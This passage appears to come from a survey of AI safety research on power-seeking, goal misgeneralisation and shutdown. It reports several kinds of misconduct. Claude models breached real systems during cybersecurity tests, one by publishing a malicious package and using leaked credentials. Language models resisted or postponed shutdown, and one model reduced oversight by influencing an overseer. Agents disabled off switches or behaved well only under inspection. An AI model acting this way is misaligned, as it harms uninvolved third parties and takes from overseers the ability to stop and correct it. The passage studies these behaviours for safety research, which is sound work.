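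The ambiguity disappears as power becomes absolute, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could achieve the best outcome for any goal. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The theory may predict little in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power takes a lot of resources and is risky.

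Gaining power also does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

### When the learned goal is not the reward

All these results assume a goal of some kind, but a trained agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on. Turner has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. In many methods, the reward only determines how the weights change during training, and the resulting policy may pursue something else in new situations.

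CoinRun, a simple platform game, became the standard illustration. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, agents could still avoid the obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the end had required the same moves in training, so both goals belonged to the training-compatible set.

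In later tests, this failure depended on the training. A standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) pursued the wrong goal even after 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right. But *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere in the level at test time. The 2023 paper also reports that an agent designed to extrapolate concepts was able to learn to go for the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels, without further information about rewards.

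The 20% result is evidence against the assumption that training selects at random among the goals compatible with it. Many odd goals would have fitted that training just as well, such as "get the coin if it is near the right-hand end, and otherwise run to the end", but the agent learned a simpler one. Forecasts about trained agents therefore need a theory of which goals training tends to produce, not just a count of the goals that fit it.

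Thorstad doubts that capable language models will show failures like the one in an older experiment, where agents trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. A model that can explain the mistake may still make it, though, and the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes went after useless keys.

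Tests for power-seeking in language models can be hard to interpret. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) took 168 samples of each model's behaviour in simulated computer systems with tools, logs and written policies. Its overall score counts both behaviours that would help with many goals and related shortcuts that may not be power-seeking, so an agent could score highly just by cutting corners.

### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

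Even an agent with a definite goal may decline power that would help achieve it. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of a person's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, not just that power is useful.

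For the same reason, Thorstad gives little weight to the fact that most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour power. Upbringing and moral learning make a person much more likely to prefer helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Thorstad expects that some values will likewise be much more likely than others in well-trained AI systems.

This is a good objection to counting goals, but it relies on training to instil the right values. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what it will do during a task. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 had fixed prices in a simulated business after describing price-fixing as unethical.

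### Unintended access in 2026

The same report examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic began checking its test records after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

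Each Claude model had to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, from a fictional target. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it with access.

Claude Mythos 5 read that a user of the target system would periodically install a certain software package. Nobody had registered that package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious package under the same name. It needed an email address, and it looked for a phone number to get one. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy the number, then found a free email service instead. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

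The flag is enough to explain this behaviour, although it looks like what the theorems describe because money, accounts and credentials are useful for almost any goal. In a causal influence diagram of the test, the account and the package would lie on a chain from the model's actions to the flag. A model could therefore have an incentive to control them even if it didn't value control for its own sake or in any other task.

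One of Anthropic's two further explanations is *biased reasoning*. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were each shown a single piece of the evidence, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps and usually explained them as part of a simulation.

The other explanation is recklessness. Just before the model committed to its plan, researchers changed the record of the test to make the internet look more real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the change. When a message stated that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

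The model's own recent actions also affected what it did. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. A fixed goal and fixed beliefs alone would not produce this difference. This supports a third criticism of the theorems, that a trained system may have no goal stable enough to predict its behaviour from.

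Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in another of the incidents. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the test network and the fictional target had the same name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A careless assumption about the task would explain this sensitivity to permission, but a general drive for control would not.

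Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. These findings are reassuring but not conclusive, because models do not always state their reasons, and Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when told its answer would be private (27% compared with 13%). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

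Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour in a real system could differ.

None of these tests directly separates a drive for control from determined pursuit of a task. Researchers could try to separate them by leaving credentials where an agent will find them, but making sure they don't help with its task. An agent that knew the credentials were useless would have no reason to take them if it cared only about the flag. If it took them anyway across many different tasks, a general tendency to acquire access would become a more plausible explanation.

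## Keeping a learning agent open to interruption

What an agent will try to control matters less if people can reliably stop it. In this section, control means people's influence over the agent, in particular whether it stops when told to. Learning makes this harder to guarantee because the agent also learns from being interrupted. A hard-wired thermostat behaves the same way each day even if someone switches it off every night, but an agent that loses reward whenever someone stops it may learn to avoid the places where this happens, or to disable the switch.

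### Two updates after one interruption

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching boxes is more important and earns the robot more reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

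"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a separate interruption policy with probability θ, and otherwise follows its own. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still converges to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

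Whether a learning algorithm has this property can depend on one term in its update. Q-learning and a close relative called Sarsa both estimate the return Q(s, a) from each action a in each state s. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′.
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

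Suppose each run ends after one box. Sorting a box earns 0.6. Going outside earns nothing, but carrying a box in then earns 1, so with γ = 0.9 the value of going outside is 0.9. One day the robot goes outside, it rains, and a person forces it to stop, which has a value of 0. The best next action would still have been to carry a box, so Q-learning's target is 0.9 and its estimate stays the same. Sarsa's target is 0. If Sarsa moves its estimate halfway, the value of going outside falls to 0.45, and the robot now prefers to sort boxes. If it rains on half of the robot's trips, Sarsa's estimate also settles at 0.45 in the long run.

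Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite MDPs where every state can be reached from every other, and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When a person overrides the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action.

The proof also requires enough exploration. A robot that people stopped on every trip would never carry a box and could not learn what carrying one is worth. The probability θ therefore has to start below 1 and rise slowly, for example as 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is a constant. This means the button sometimes does nothing early in training, which would be hard to accept if the robot were dangerous.

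Ignoring interruptions also leaves an agent unprepared for them. A robot that assumes nobody will stop it again has no reason to put down a fragile load before a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### When someone changes the agent's actions

An agent's actions may differ from the ones it chose because a person presses a stop button, a safety filter blocks some actions, or a damaged motor fails. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) models all of these cases by adding one function to an MDP, P(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

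An agent can work around such changes by steering towards states where people interfere less, for instance by hiding or disabling a switch, or by shaping its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to interfere. Langlois and Everitt use influence diagrams like those for control incentives to show that which of these an algorithm learns depends on the equation it solves.

They tested this with an agent that chooses to work either in a simulation or in reality. In either place, it can complete its task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy and aborts the run, with a penalty of 3, if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. In 10% of runs, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose. The average rewards below follow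 from these rules.

| Algorithm | Chosen place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, using its own policy's next action | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, using the action carried out | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

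Always choosing reality and completing the task would earn 1.8. Q-learning does far worse because it behaves as if the supervisor did not exist, and the supervisor catches it almost every time. Ordinary Sarsa takes future interference into account, so it avoids reality, but it doesn't change its behaviour to pass the inspection. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that earn most, find a policy that behaves well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure may be preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

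The modified Sarsa ignores interruptions when learning, even though it learns about its own current policy. This corrects an explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a grid where an agent crossing one square has a 50% chance of being stopped unless it first takes a detour to disable the mechanism. The paper attributes safe behaviour there to *off-policy* learning, in which an algorithm learns about a policy other than the one it follows.

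When Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in that grid, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the off switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves were then random. The two algorithms that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, because they ignored all changes to their actions, including harmful ones. The other two avoided it. Designers can prevent this problem if they can present the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the interruption as a change to the agent's action, so the choice of boundary matters here too.

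These methods are hard to apply to the largest current systems. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) argue that safe interruptibility does not work with policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward and are common in training language models. They add that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent might still avoid shutdown in a new situation.

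### The off-switch game

Instead of hiding interruptions from the learning process, designers could give the agent a reason to allow them. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

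Suppose the action is worth 1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot leaves its off switch alone and lets the person decide, a person who knows the action's value will allow it only when it is good. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 on average, 0.4 more than acting at once.

The robot gains from waiting because the person's decision carries information about the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth only 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

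The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot learns what the person wants. If the robot's action has a 0.95 probability of being good, acting is worth 0.9 and deferring is worth 0.95, so the advantage is only 0.05. In general, when the probability p of a good action is at least 0.5, the advantage is 1 − p, which falls to zero when the robot is certain the action is good.

A person who sometimes makes the wrong decision can reverse the robot's choice. If the person errs with probability e whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

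| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

In this example, the robot defers only if the person's error rate is below its own chance of being wrong. If the robot has a 60% chance of being right, the person's error rate must be below 40%; if it has a 95% chance, the rate must be below 5%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with a boundedly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

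A robot is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. If the robot's beliefs are accurate, little is lost when it stops deferring, because by then it is usually right. But a robot that is confident and wrong is dangerous, because it will ignore the person when they most need to correct it. Thornley and colleagues also object that the robot must already have the goal of serving the person, and giving it that goal is a large part of the problem designers have not solved.

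### Defining when people are in control

An agent can obey every instruction and still undermine people's control, for example by deceiving them about when to give one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a policy as *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever a person tells it to, even if an experimenter sets that instruction from outside.
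- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting it continue would be worse for them.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down at that point would not leave the person worse off, on average, than a chosen neutral level.

Suppose a heating controller removes the manual valves from a house, so that switching it off in winter would burst the pipes. The controller may still obey instructions and report honestly, and its owner may rightly decide never to switch it off. The third condition rules out this way of becoming indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that any policy meeting all three conditions gives the person at least the neutral level of utility on average.

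Carey and Everitt contrast this with *shutdown alignment*, which requires only that the agent shut down when it should. A chatbot could manipulate a user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they ask. It would shut down at the right times, but a user who wanted it to obey could not make it do so. Obedience and vigilance together protect a user who changes their mind in this way. They prove that both hold exactly when the agent would still serve the person at least as well as shutting down would, after any change in the person's wishes and instructions that leaves them vigilant.

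The definition still permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, if letting it continue is still better for them overall. But the definition is stricter than the one in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), which allows an agent to resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision, as long as it eventually shuts down.

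None of the earlier methods that Carey and Everitt examine meets their definition without strong assumptions. *Utility indifference* compensates the agent for a shutdown, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing the instruction. Such an agent plans as if the instruction will never come, and might create helper programs that keep running after the agent shuts down. *Causal indifference* makes the agent plan for both possible instructions while ignoring its own effect on which one it receives. This removes the reason to create helpers that will not stop, but does not give the agent a reason to keep the person well informed.

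Carey and Everitt's own method maximises reward subject to the three conditions, so it meets them if any policy can. But vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the person, and designers who could specify that exactly would have much less need for an off switch.

### Training an agent to be neutral about shutdown

Another proposal targets the agent's preference for staying in operation, which avoids having to specify what is good for people. In an earlier theorem, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley showed that under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects a better outcome when nobody does, and will press the button itself if it expects a better outcome from shutdown.

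Thornley and colleagues note that such theorems assume *complete* preferences, meaning that the agent can rank any two outcomes, even if only as exactly equal. They propose training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a short run with two coins to an equally short run with one, but has no preference between either and a longer run, however many coins the longer one contains. "Preference" here describes only behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

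To train this behaviour, they place an agent in the same small grid many times. A button delays the end of the run, and the agent cannot remember its earlier choices. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in run i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run both times so far. In its third run, the best coins earn 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and 1.11 if it chooses the short one. Variety therefore pays, but an agent without memory can achieve it only by choosing at random.

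In the main grid, agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the delay button. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time, and their choice of run length had an entropy of 0.99 bits out of a possible 1. They collected 90% of what was available in runs of the length they chose, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents.

An agent with no preference about how long it runs might choose at random whether to obey a shutdown request, which would be a poor way to decide. Thornley and colleagues reply that a deployed agent will usually face uncertain outcomes, and that such a "neutral" agent should not give up value to change the odds of a short or long run. Under further assumptions, it ranks options by adding up their value for each possible length, without weighting by probability. Suppose a short run is worth 2 and a long one 4. If the agent allows shutdown, the run will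 be short with probability 0.9. Resisting makes the run long with probability 0.9 but lowers the value of either run by 0.5. An ordinary agent expects 2.2 from allowing shutdown and 3.3 from resisting, so it resists. A neutral agent scores allowing shutdown at 2 + 4 = 6 and resisting at 1.5 + 3.5 = 5, so it allows shutdown. This argument assumes that resisting always lowers the value of the run.

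In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks in grids not used in training. With two standard algorithms, the networks' choice of run length had an entropy of about 0.75 bits, and they collected 11% and 18% more of the available coins than ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices reduced overfitting. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice descriptions of such grids. On 1,000 new questions, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times.

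These scores don't reflect the reward an agent can lose by choosing run lengths at random. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run one worth 4, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 3, while an ordinary agent gets 4. Both have a perfect score, because each is scored only against what was available in the length it chose. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Thornley and colleagues expect neutral agents to be useful in uncertain environments, where they would not need to choose lengths at random, but this has not been tested.

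The most direct test of shutdown behaviour gave a mixed result. Cullen and colleagues offered the language model a chance to reduce oversight by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary model took it in 91% of 100 cases, and the model with the new training in 47%. The reduction is large, but the theory predicts a rate near zero, since preserving oversight was the better choice for a run of any given length. The 47% rate looks more like the random choice the model had learned in training than a settled unwillingness to give anything up for a longer run.

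### Shutdown tests on language models

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that language models usually stop when told to, but some do not, and how often they stop depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording. The instruction in these tests is text that the model can ignore, whereas safe interruptibility concerns a button that overrides the agent's action. The tests also do not update the models' weights, so they measure the results of earlier training, not what a model would learn from repeated interruptions.

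In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5) avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

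Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared, as it did when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Under the theorems about shutdown, a stable preference for survival would lead to resistance, which should have continued after both changes. Conflicting instructions better explain most of these results, although Grok 4's persistence shows that clearer instructions do not always work quickly.

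In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any one set, at 11.7%. In most failures on the two benchmark sets, the model issued its next command rather than openly refusing.

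Some models continued after confirming the signature, often giving unfinished work as the reason. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a shutdown on the grounds that it had fixed a bug but not submitted the fix. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but these cases violate obedience as Carey and Everitt define it, which requires an agent to shut down every time it is told to. The tests did not measure vigilance or caution.

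The off-switch game assumes the robot knows who is pressing the switch. Without the signature system, non-compliance on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5. The system also came with a reminder about how to check requests, so doubts about who sent them may not explain the whole increase.

Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests, again unsigned, in files the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones, while Qwen stopped for none. If an agent obeys every request to stop, then anyone who can put text in front of it can stop it.
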